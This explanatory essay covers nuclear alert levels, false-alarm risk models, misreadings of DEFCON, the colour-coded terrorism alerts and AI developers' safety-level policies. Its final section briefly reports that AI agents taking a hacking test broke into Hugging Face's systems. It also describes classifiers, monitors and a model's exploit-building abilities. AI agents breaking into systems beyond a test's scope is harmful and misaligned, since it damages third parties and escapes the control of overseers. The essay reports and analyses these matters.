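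Those records support both views. In a reply among the deleted pages, the CIA called the Soviet alert "worrisome" and accepted that, without better warning from Washington, another officer in Perroots's position might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". In a separate study of how the Soviet alliance expected nuclear war to begin, which the archive published for the first time, CIA analysts admitted that they did not know how much the war scare reflected real fear.

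Perroots's restraint did no harm, and the Soviet alert ended without an American alert in response. But he was partly lucky, since he gave his advice without having seen the most frightening report. If the Soviet Union had been planning to attack, the same advice would have left American aircraft exposed on their runways.

### A model of war by mistake

In their main paper, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the risk that a false alarm would convince American or Russian leaders that they were under attack and lead them to launch what they thought was a counterattack.

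Their model follows NORAD's system of conference calls. A signal from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators check it. If a second type confirms the signal, officials hold a Threat Assessment Conference. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how one of these calls, about a false report of a missile launched off Oregon, woke Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, on 3 October 1979. If NORAD is highly confident that an attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, at which the President decides whether to launch.

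A crisis lowers the standard of evidence for an attack. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the political situation, and that any two were enough. When intelligence already pointed to war, one sensor could be sufficient, and NORAD might treat a broken sensor as a sign of sabotage. Barrett and colleagues therefore assume in their model that only a Threat Assessment Conference can lead to a Missile Attack Conference in calm periods, but that in a crisis an unresolved Missile Display Conference can too. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year, but never more than two Threat Assessment Conferences.

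The arithmetic treats false alarms as random events that arrive at a steady average rate:

$$x=\sum_i x_i\prod_j p_{ij}\qquad\qquad P(t)=1-e^{-xt}$$

Here $x_i$ is the yearly rate of one kind of false alarm, and each $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one of the further conditions for war is met, such as leaders deciding to launch. Multiplying $x_i$ by these chances gives the yearly rate of mistaken launches from that kind of alarm, and adding the rates for all kinds gives the total, $x$. The second formula turns this total into the chance of at least one war from a mistaken launch in $t$ years. For example, a rate of 0.02 a year means a chance of about 18 per cent over ten years.

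The chance that operators fail to clear a false alarm in time is $e^{-w/y}$, where $w$ is the time leaders have to decide and $y$ is the average time it takes to clear an alarm. Suppose $y$ is 3.5 minutes. If a missile seemed to come from Russian soil, the United States might have about 20 minutes to decide, and about 0.3 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved. If it seemed to come from a nearby submarine, leaders might have 3.25 minutes, and about 40 per cent would remain unresolved.

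| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis each year | 0 to 6 per cent, most likely 2 | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba, 1962 |
| Average time to clear a false alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier studies |
| Chance of launch after a false Missile Attack Conference in calm times | Averages one in three | One case, a Norwegian research rocket that Russia briefly mistook for a missile in 1995 |
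| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, averaging one in two | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. The average result was a 2 per cent chance of inadvertent war each year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Nine-tenths of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

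Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk, although the inputs imply only about 14 hours of crisis in an average year. In this model, an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The engineer Martin Hellman, whose estimate of how often crises occur was used in the model, judges that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of the risk of the whole nuclear era up to the time he was writing.

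These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Because they had no examples of a false alarm reaching a president in a crisis, the authors treated every probability of launch from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. The absence of any such war in 37 years rules out only an annual risk above about 8 per cent. The authors advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers.

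They also assumed that Russian procedures work much like American ones, which Podvig's research makes doubtful. Soviet commanders planned to wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch. If Russian commanders would still wait, the model exaggerates the risk from Russian false alarms. But since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable warning of a missile launch, and Podvig can't say for certain what commanders would do now.

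### DEFCON as a stand-in for tension

The model depends on how often crises happen and how long they last, but no instrument records international tension. Barrett and colleagues used DEFCON 3 or higher as a rough marker of a crisis because DEFCON changes have dates and cover most of the nuclear age. The 13 days in the table run from the day senior officials learned of the missiles in Cuba to the settlement, while the 30 days are the time American forces spent at DEFCON 3 or 2. Measuring the crisis by the alert instead of the diplomacy therefore more than doubles its length.

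The DEFCON marker also counts some of the wrong events and misses others. American forces went to DEFCON 3 in 1973 and 2001, but the paper doubts that the 1973 crisis carried the same risk of war as the Cuban missile crisis, and the 2001 alert was a response to terrorists. Soviet forces went on alert in 1968 and in the early 1980s without a worldwide change of DEFCON. Counting only Cuba gives one crisis in 50 years, and a looser count gives three. If leaders launch by mistake only in crises, the looser count roughly triples the estimated risk of war.

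Using DEFCON this way also confuses tension with readiness, and LeMay and Sagan disagreed about the effects of readiness. In the model, crises arrive at random, whatever either government does with its forces. The model leaves out deliberate attack, which LeMay hoped to deter, so an alert that prevented a Soviet attack and then lasted another week would count only as an extra week of danger.

The model includes one test of lower readiness. If both countries secretly took their forces off alert half the time, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that a false alarm during the time off alert could not lead to a launch. The estimate of the benefit is useful if the rest of the model is right, but it doesn't show whether an enemy would be tempted to attack.

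The records from 1962 are the best evidence because they connect particular measures to particular hazards. Sending bombers to more airfields makes them harder to destroy, while fitting nuclear weapons to fighters or accepting a single sensor as proof of attack leaves less room for error. A DEFCON order can include both kinds of measure, so whether it adds to the danger depends largely on which measures a command has assigned to that level and how much of the activity the other side can see and understand.

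## How the public reads alert levels

No published survey or experiment appears to have examined what people think a DEFCON level means. The evidence comes from films, games, press explainers and websites, which show what their makers believed or thought an audience would accept, but not how many people are mistaken. Researchers know more about the colour-coded terrorism alert system that the American government ran from 2002 to 2011, because officials addressed it to the public and several reviewers examined how it worked.

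### Misreadings of DEFCON

The most common mistake is to treat the alert level as a probability of war, and even writers trying to correct their readers make it. An Air & Space Magazine article on the system's history says that "the lower the number, the higher the worry" and that DEFCON 1 means imminent war, then compares a raised DEFCON to the call for battle stations on a warship. A captain can call battle stations for a drill or out of caution, so the comparison fits a scale of readiness rather than the rating of danger the article has just described.

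In the film *WarGames* (1983), a computer at NORAD shows officers a simulated Soviet attack, which they mistake for a real one, and they move to DEFCON 1 as it develops. The film has the numbers in the right order, and its officers use DEFCON properly, to prepare for the attack they believe is coming. But viewers see the number fall as war approaches, and could easily conclude that it measures how close war is.

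In the computer game *DEFCON*, which Introversion Software released in 2006, the level falls from 5 to 1 on a timer whatever the players do, and they can launch nuclear missiles only once it reaches 1. In the real system, commanders can stop at any level or go back to an earlier one, and no level gives them permission to launch.

Some people read the numbers backwards and say "DEFCON 5", the level for ordinary peacetime, when they mean an emergency. Air & Space Magazine notes that screenwriters often get the scale wrong, and the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes calls the mistake "DEFCON Five". The 1995 video game *Defcon 5* is about an alien attack on a mining station. The error is understandable because hurricane categories and many other familiar scales count upwards. It usually does little harm because the context makes the meaning clear, but someone who reads only that forces have "returned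 to DEFCON 5" may think the alert has been raised.

American commands can be at different DEFCONs, as they were in October 1962. The idea that one DEFCON covers all forces is harder to correct because it is sometimes true. Washington can order a worldwide level, and command posts display a DEFCON on the wall. The Aviationist reproduces a 1972 photograph of a missile warning centre whose wall panel shows a simulated level.

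Military people can be unsure what the levels mean too. When the captain of the USS Wisconsin announced DEFCON 2 in January 1991, one officer picked up a spy novel to find out what it meant, according to the reporter on board.

### Websites that publish a "current" level

The US government keeps the current DEFCON level secret, as a senior defence official confirmed in February 2022. Many people still search for it, and private websites offer an answer.

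Defcon Level, one of these sites, advertises "today's" level as a "real-time threat assessment". The Aviationist tells readers that the real level is secret and refers them to the site for an estimate. In May 2025 the estimate was DEFCON 3, which The Aviationist attributed to the war in Ukraine and President Putin's order placing Russian nuclear forces on alert. The site again displayed DEFCON 3 in mid-November 2026.

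The site's editors can follow wars, speeches and ship movements, but they can't see the orders that set a DEFCON, so their estimate is a hazard rating expressed in DEFCON numbers. No worldwide DEFCON 3 on the public record has lasted much longer than a month, so it is doubtful that American forces as a whole spent long periods at that level in 2025 and 2026. Some individual commands may well have, particularly during the war with Iran. The site gives a separate status for each of the 11 combatant commands, but nobody outside the government can check them.

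Because the actual DEFCON level is secret, readers can't check a site's estimates of it as they would a weather forecast, and the site doesn't lose credibility when it is wrong. The site also has a shop, a page of gold prices and a guide to surviving a nuclear attack, so it has some commercial interest in worried visitors.

Another private group, the DEFCON Warning System, is more candid, stating that it has no connection with the government and that its levels do not represent the alert status of any military force.

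### The 90-day requirement of 2026

In autumn 2026, several commentators interpreted a long-term plan to make American bases self-sufficient as a warning of attack, although the plan involved no change in alert level.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan called FORTRESS America on 30 September. His main promise, quoted in Vincent's *Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new 'FORTRESS America' program office* (2026), was that every major base in the country would generate its own power, so that it could keep working if an enemy took down the civilian grid. In a memo dated 6 October, Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told eight senior officials to name representatives to a new programme office. The office would develop an implementation plan and work on energy, supply chains, stockpiles, base protection, and satellites and radio frequencies. Hegseth also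 wanted rare earths, semiconductors and propellants to come from American producers, according to webindia123's *US launches "FORTRESS America" to make military bases independent of civilian grid* (2026).

The 90-day figure has a less certain origin. It does not appear in Vincent's account of the announcement and the memo. Fox News' *Pentagon's FORTRESS initiative preps US bases for 90-day survival* reported it on 25 October. The next day, *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026) described it as a requirement the Pentagon was still developing and said Fox had found it in internal planning documents. *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026) instead attributed a three-month standard to Hegseth's memo. Either way, bases would have to supply their own water, fuel, communications and electricity.

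Many readers would have learned of the plan through headlines. Fox called it a "doomsday plan", and the British entertainment site LADbible repeated the phrase in *US military making doomsday plans in case of WW3 breaking out* (2026). Kyrylenko's *FORTRESS America* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, was subtitled "The Pentagon Prepares for War on American Soil".

Russel Honoré, the retired general who led the military relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, gave the most considered version. In *Department of Defense's 90-day warning signals possible attack*, Honoré (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had told bases to prepare for "an apparent attack on the grid" while telling civilians nothing clear about the threat. He argued that governors and other civilian leaders have a right to know about credible threats. The British government had also just advised households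 to keep three days' supplies, so the two announcements looked like responses to the same secret. Lin found no sign that the governments had coordinated them.

The Pentagon explained the plan differently. Hegseth called it an insurance policy, and Skinner (2026) reported in *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages* that officials had not described it as a response to any specific imminent threat. People insure their houses without expecting a fire that month, because the loss would be severe and the risk lasts for years.

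Officials could have other reasons for denying that an attack was imminent, so the timetable is better evidence than their denials. A senior defence official told reporters on 20 October that staff were still assessing the needs of about 500 bases and that fully meeting the goal could take decades. In *Reshaping Defense*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cancian (2026) likewise expected Hegseth's initiatives to "face a long process". A government that expected an attack within months would need faster measures, such as flying aircraft out of a base, as commanders at RAF Mildenhall did when a threat worried them that November.

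The aim was also older than the announcement. Ten years earlier, a DoD directive (2016) dealt with the risks that energy and water disruptions pose to bases. The Army had been seeking private power projects that could keep critical work going at several bases for at least 14 days without the grid. It had also run "black start" exercises, which test whether a base can restart after losing power. Such preparations are useful even if nobody attacks. An Army official told Defense One (2025) that after Hurricane Helene, two bases that had practised were running again within an hour, while one that had not took days.

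The alarmed readers had some grounds for concern. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesperson, said that the country could no longer rely on two oceans for protection, and described how supply chains would break "when" a major war came. American agencies had warned publicly in February 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were inside the networks of energy and water companies, possibly to disrupt them in a future conflict. The plan is therefore good evidence that officials took a long-term danger seriously, but very weak evidence that they expected an attack soon. Honoré's complaint about the lack of advice to civilians is valid either way, since a long blackout would affect them too.

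### The colour-coded terrorism alert

President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002 with Homeland Security Presidential Directive 3. The directive used five colours to describe the risk of a terrorist attack, based on both how likely an attack was and how serious it could be. It also attached protective measures to each colour.

| Colour | Stated risk | Some of the measures for federal agencies |
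|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff; regularly assess buildings for weaknesses |
| Blue | Guarded | Check emergency communications; update response procedures |
| Yellow | Elevated | Watch critical places more closely; coordinate plans with nearby authorities |
| Orange | High | Take extra precautions at public events; limit access to threatened buildings |
| Red | Severe | Position emergency teams in advance; close public and government buildings |

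A single colour indicated both the level of danger and the level of preparation. Federal agencies had to respond to it, but states, cities and companies could decide for themselves. When the national level rose to orange, a small-town police chief learned that the national risk was "high" and had to guess whether that justified paying officers overtime.

Officials raised the national alert level from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004. During the orange alert of February 2003, they suggested that households keep duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against chemical or biological weapons, and shoppers emptied the shelves of some hardware stores. The government never lowered the national level to blue or green. Lowering it to blue would have saved little money because many precautions had become routine, and an attack soon afterwards would have embarrassed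 whoever approved the change.

Later alerts were narrower. In August 2004 the government raised the level to orange only for the financial sector in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, and named the buildings it thought terrorists had watched. Guards at those buildings knew what to do, but the public learned within days that much of the surveillance was several years old. The only red alert, in August 2006, applied to flights from Britain to the United States after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners.

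The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent questionnaires about three of the orange alerts to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories for its review of the system, *Communication Protocols and Risk Communication Principles Can Assist in Refining the Advisory System* (2004). The Department of Homeland Security had no documented procedure for telling them about a change in alert level, and some first heard about changes from the news. Many wanted to know more about the nature, place and timing of the threat. Federal agencies also reported that they already kept security high at yellow, so they added few new measures at orange and their posture changed much less than the directive implied.

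The organisations gave these answers themselves and might have overstated how well they were already protected. Their answers about the lack of information are more reliable, because the auditors also found no written procedure.

*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen 2007, in *International Security*) explained the failure in terms of incentives. Most of the people the federal government wanted to act did not work for it. A mayor or a company would pay for extra guards only if they saw convincing information or had learned from experience to trust the government's judgment. The colours gave little information, and repeated alerts without a visible attack weakened that trust. Shapiro and Cohen proposed a system built on trust, with fair procedures for deciding when to warn people.

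Their argument is mainly about how such a system has to work, and it doesn't establish how much protection the country lost. An alert that prevents an attack also looks like a false alarm to outsiders, so it is hard for officials to earn trust even when their warnings are good. That is a reason to explain each warning as fully as secrecy allows.

Another possible cause of distrust was politics. In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), the sociologist Robb Willer compared 26 government warnings with 131 Gallup polls taken between 2001 and 2004. President Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, which suggests that warnings increased support for him generally.

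That effect is smaller than the usual margin of error of a single poll, so only an average over many polls could reveal it. Some of the warnings did not change the colour, and some came when other news might have affected approval. Willer's results also don't show why officials issued the warnings. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, later wrote in *The Test of Our Times* (2009) that senior colleagues had pressed unsuccessfully for a higher level just before the 2004 election, and that he had wondered whether politics was involved.

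In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, gave a task force 60 days to review the colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System. Frances Townsend, who had been George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, and William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, chaired the task force. It found that the system worked reasonably well for governments and other institutions but poorly for the public, which had lost confidence in it. The members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but they recommended fewer levels, a lower baseline and a firmer commitment to lowering the level after an alert.

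Napolitano went further and replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System in April 2011. The new system has no permanent level. Officials issue an alert only when there is a credible threat, and call the alert "elevated", or "imminent" if the threat is also specific and about to happen. Each alert explains the threat as far as possible, advises people what to do and expires on a set date unless officials decide to extend it.

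The department issued no such alerts in the first four and a half years. In December 2015 it added bulletins, which describe general trends and can be less specific than alerts. The new system had avoided a permanent yellow level, but officials evidently still wanted a way to tell the public they were worried when they had no particular plot to report. Britain had separated danger from posture in 2006 by giving each its own scale.

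### How much a known change reveals

The public can reasonably read DEFCON as a sign of danger, even though it is officially defined as a scale of preparation. Officials see intelligence that the public does not, and they seldom interrupt training and recall staff for no reason. If they raise readiness more often when an attack is coming than when it isn't, raised readiness is evidence of danger.

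A reported rise in the alert level, meaning one that outsiders hear about and believe, is weaker evidence that an opponent is preparing to attack if officials often raise the level for other reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opponent is preparing to attack American forces in 10 of every 1,000 months.

| What is happening | Reported rises in 1,000 months |
|---|---|
| An opponent is preparing to attack (10 months) | 5 |
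| No attack is coming, but officials take a precaution | 10 |
| No attack is coming, but officials want to send a signal | 5 |
| No attack is coming, and outsiders mistake an exercise for a real change | 5 |

Outsiders hear of 25 rises, and an attack is in preparation during 5 of them:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{rise})=\frac{5}{5+10+5+5}=20\%$$

In this example, news of a rise in the alert level increases the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. That is a good reason to pay attention, but four out of five rises do not mean that an attack is coming. If officials were more cautious and raised the level as a precaution in 30 months instead of 10, the chance after a rise would fall to about 11 per cent. Learning that the rise was not an exercise would increase the chance from 20 per cent to 25.

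The absence of a reported rise in readiness is also weak evidence that no attack is coming. Outsiders hear of no rise in the other 975 months, but an attack is in preparation during 5 of them, or about 0.5 per cent. In those 5 months, the opponent may have hidden its plans, or officials may have kept readiness low to avoid provoking it.

People learn less from a change in alert level during a crisis they already know about, because officials then tend to raise readiness whether or not an attack is coming. Suppose an attack is being prepared in 10 of 100 tense months, and officials raise the level in 8 of those 10 months and in 45 of the other 90. A rise then increases the chance that an attack is being prepared from 10 per cent to only about 15. Someone who has followed the news already knows most of what they could learn from the change.

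The calculation also assumes that the opponent's plans do not depend on the alert or on any American operation that goes with it, although in Korea in 1976 they could have.

A real change in alert level is informative because the officials who order it may know something the public doesn't. The websites' estimates are based on published news and contain none of that private knowledge, so they should not make a reader who has already seen the news more worried.

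## What AI developers' levels require, and how they have been applied

An AI developer writes its own levels, applies them to its own products and decides when to change them. Of the three best-known policies, Anthropic's now defines levels as sets of safeguards, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's define them by what a model can do, which makes them closer to hazard ratings with precautions attached.

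### How the meaning of "AI Safety Level" changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Each level also had its own precautions, so "ASL" came to mean both a class of systems and the precautions required for it.

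In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped using the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) for models. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026), ASL now refers to groups of safeguards and "previously also referred to models". Anthropic gave the capability level that triggers stronger safeguards a separate name, the capability threshold. It could then strengthen the protections against one danger, such as help with biological weapons, without moving a whole model into a new class.

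The older meaning remained in use, even at Anthropic. Five months after the change, the company's note on version 2.1 still referred to "ASL-N models", though in discussing a commitment from the earlier policy. When Anthropic announced its first ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it said it could not rule out "ASL-3 risks". Axios reported that the company had put the new model at Level 3 of a four-point scale, meaning that it posed a significantly higher risk.

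Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also calls OpenAI's Critical rating a "threat level". This is a smaller mistake than the one about ASL-3, because Critical does describe a dangerous ability. It is still a mistake because OpenAI bases the rating on what a model could do with the right tools and access, and the danger to the public also depends on the safeguards around the model.

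### What Anthropic kept and dropped in version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

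Anthropic (2026) explained why it was giving this up when it announced version 3.0. It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and governments had moved slowly. The protections it had in mind for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of AI models from SL1 to SL5. It had concluded that SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

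Anthropic instead split the policy into two parts. One lists the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do. The other makes recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It reasons that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public goals that are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

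ASL-3 remained as the name for protections already in use. These include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. Anthropic promises not to weaken these protections. In an appendix, it explains that it still uses ASLs for current safeguards but has found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future ones. For more capable models, it would rather specify what a developer must be able to argue about the risk.

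The change makes the policy easier to adapt but harder to check. An inspector can check whether two people must approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but whether a company has made "a strong argument" that its model is safe depends on who is judging, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public list of versions, which with the changelog gives this history:

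| Version | In force from | Main changes to triggers, levels or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First levels, covering both models and safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASL means safeguards only; separate capability thresholds |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; threshold for AI research split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
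| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; no fixed controls for future levels |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause in any circumstances |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
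| 3.4 | July 2026 | Stricter threshold for AI research; fewer staff entitled to unredacted risk reports |

### Anthropic's triggers and the people who apply them

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The second concerns new kinds of weapon. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage something important because people rely on them heavily and they have wide access. The fourth covers AI that dramatically speeds up research, especially AI research.

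In May 2026, Anthropic revised the second threshold to require greater model capability but less severe harm. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help teams such as "moderately resourced expert-backed" ones cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model must now be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. In both versions, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

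Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The board also approves any changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

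Anthropic must still delay work in some cases. If it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every close competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information about competitors needed to tell whether either rule applies.

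The policy has no procedure for a stand-down from ASL-3. That may be reasonable, since a model's knowledge of biology does not fade, but someone could later show that an ability was less dangerous than it seemed. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the new safeguards if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Compliance has been imperfect in small ways. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one encouraged rushed work. Outsiders know about the lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. The current policy requires a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company has followed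 its main procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A capability is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. A model with a High capability requires safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability also requires them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended computers, for example, could do damage before any customer uses it.

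A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI repeated both criteria in its 2026 announcements.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

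The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses critical capability levels. These are levels of ability at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory approach to models that might evade human control. Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for several of them and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before release. For the AI research levels, it also requires a safety case for large-scale use inside the company.

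The company also sets an earlier alert threshold for its tests, to gain time before a model reaches the level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. A journalist could accurately have written in a headline that the model had "triggered a warning", though the full set of required measures did not yet apply.

| Policy | Trigger | Required safeguards | Who decides | Provision for lowering |
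|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four capability or usage thresholds | ASL-3 or stronger for weapons; security projects, monitoring and risk reports for AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | No set procedure; a promise to keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong |
| OpenAI, High (2025 framework) | Ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | May relax requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without safeguards |
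| OpenAI, Critical (2025 framework) | Ability to open up new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well | The same | The same |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Critical capability level, with an earlier alert threshold | Stronger security and an approved safety case | Internal governance bodies | No set procedure; the company can revise the framework |

None of the three policies lets a government or an outside evaluator raise a level. They also have no rule like the one in force protection that makes a condition easier to raise than to lower.

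### Safeguards without proof of danger

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had passed the threshold that requires them. It could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it chose to apply the safeguards while it continued testing.

One of its tests was a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those written with only the internet. With about ten people in each group, the margins of error were 13 points either way. The trial is fair evidence that the model helped with planning, but it could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory, where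 many of the practical difficulties lie.

Anthropic switched on classifiers that screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorize access to the model's weights, and others limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

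Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security was supposed to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from many users getting round the filters, so theft by one of a few skilled employees would add little. That may be right, but anyone who had learned in April what ASL-3 security meant would have been out of date by the time Anthropic applied it. The meaning of NORAD's Normal Readiness had changed in the same way in 1959.

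Later research did not settle whether the precaution was necessary. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it had supported produced ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model met its threshold, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had tested the model on laboratory protocols, virology problems and the practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. Its safeguards included bans for offending accounts and a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier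 picked out biological topics and a second model checked the answers.

Outsiders could read the system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, and could try to get around the filters. A few organisations had more access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, ran some of the tests of GPT-5, and British government researchers tested its safeguards. The security measures protecting the model's weights were much harder to verify, because describing them in detail would help a thief.

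The two decisions reduced the risk of releasing an unsafe model while experts argued. But because of them, an "ASL-3" or "High" designation does not show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found that it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, because it was uncertain itself.

### The first Critical rating

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra in 2026 rested on stronger evidence. It followed an accident in which agents running on other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra, because of the incident and not because of a rating. It also tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

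OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. As Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI took precautions without first confirming the capability. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, added protection for the weights, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

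The finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the testers measured:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Google's V8 browser engine that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
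- In tests led by experts, the model built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

These tests match the first definition of Critical fairly well, since Astra found unknown flaws in hardened software and exploited them. The definition also requires flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described only a few examples. It judged from the whole body of evidence that the model met the threshold.

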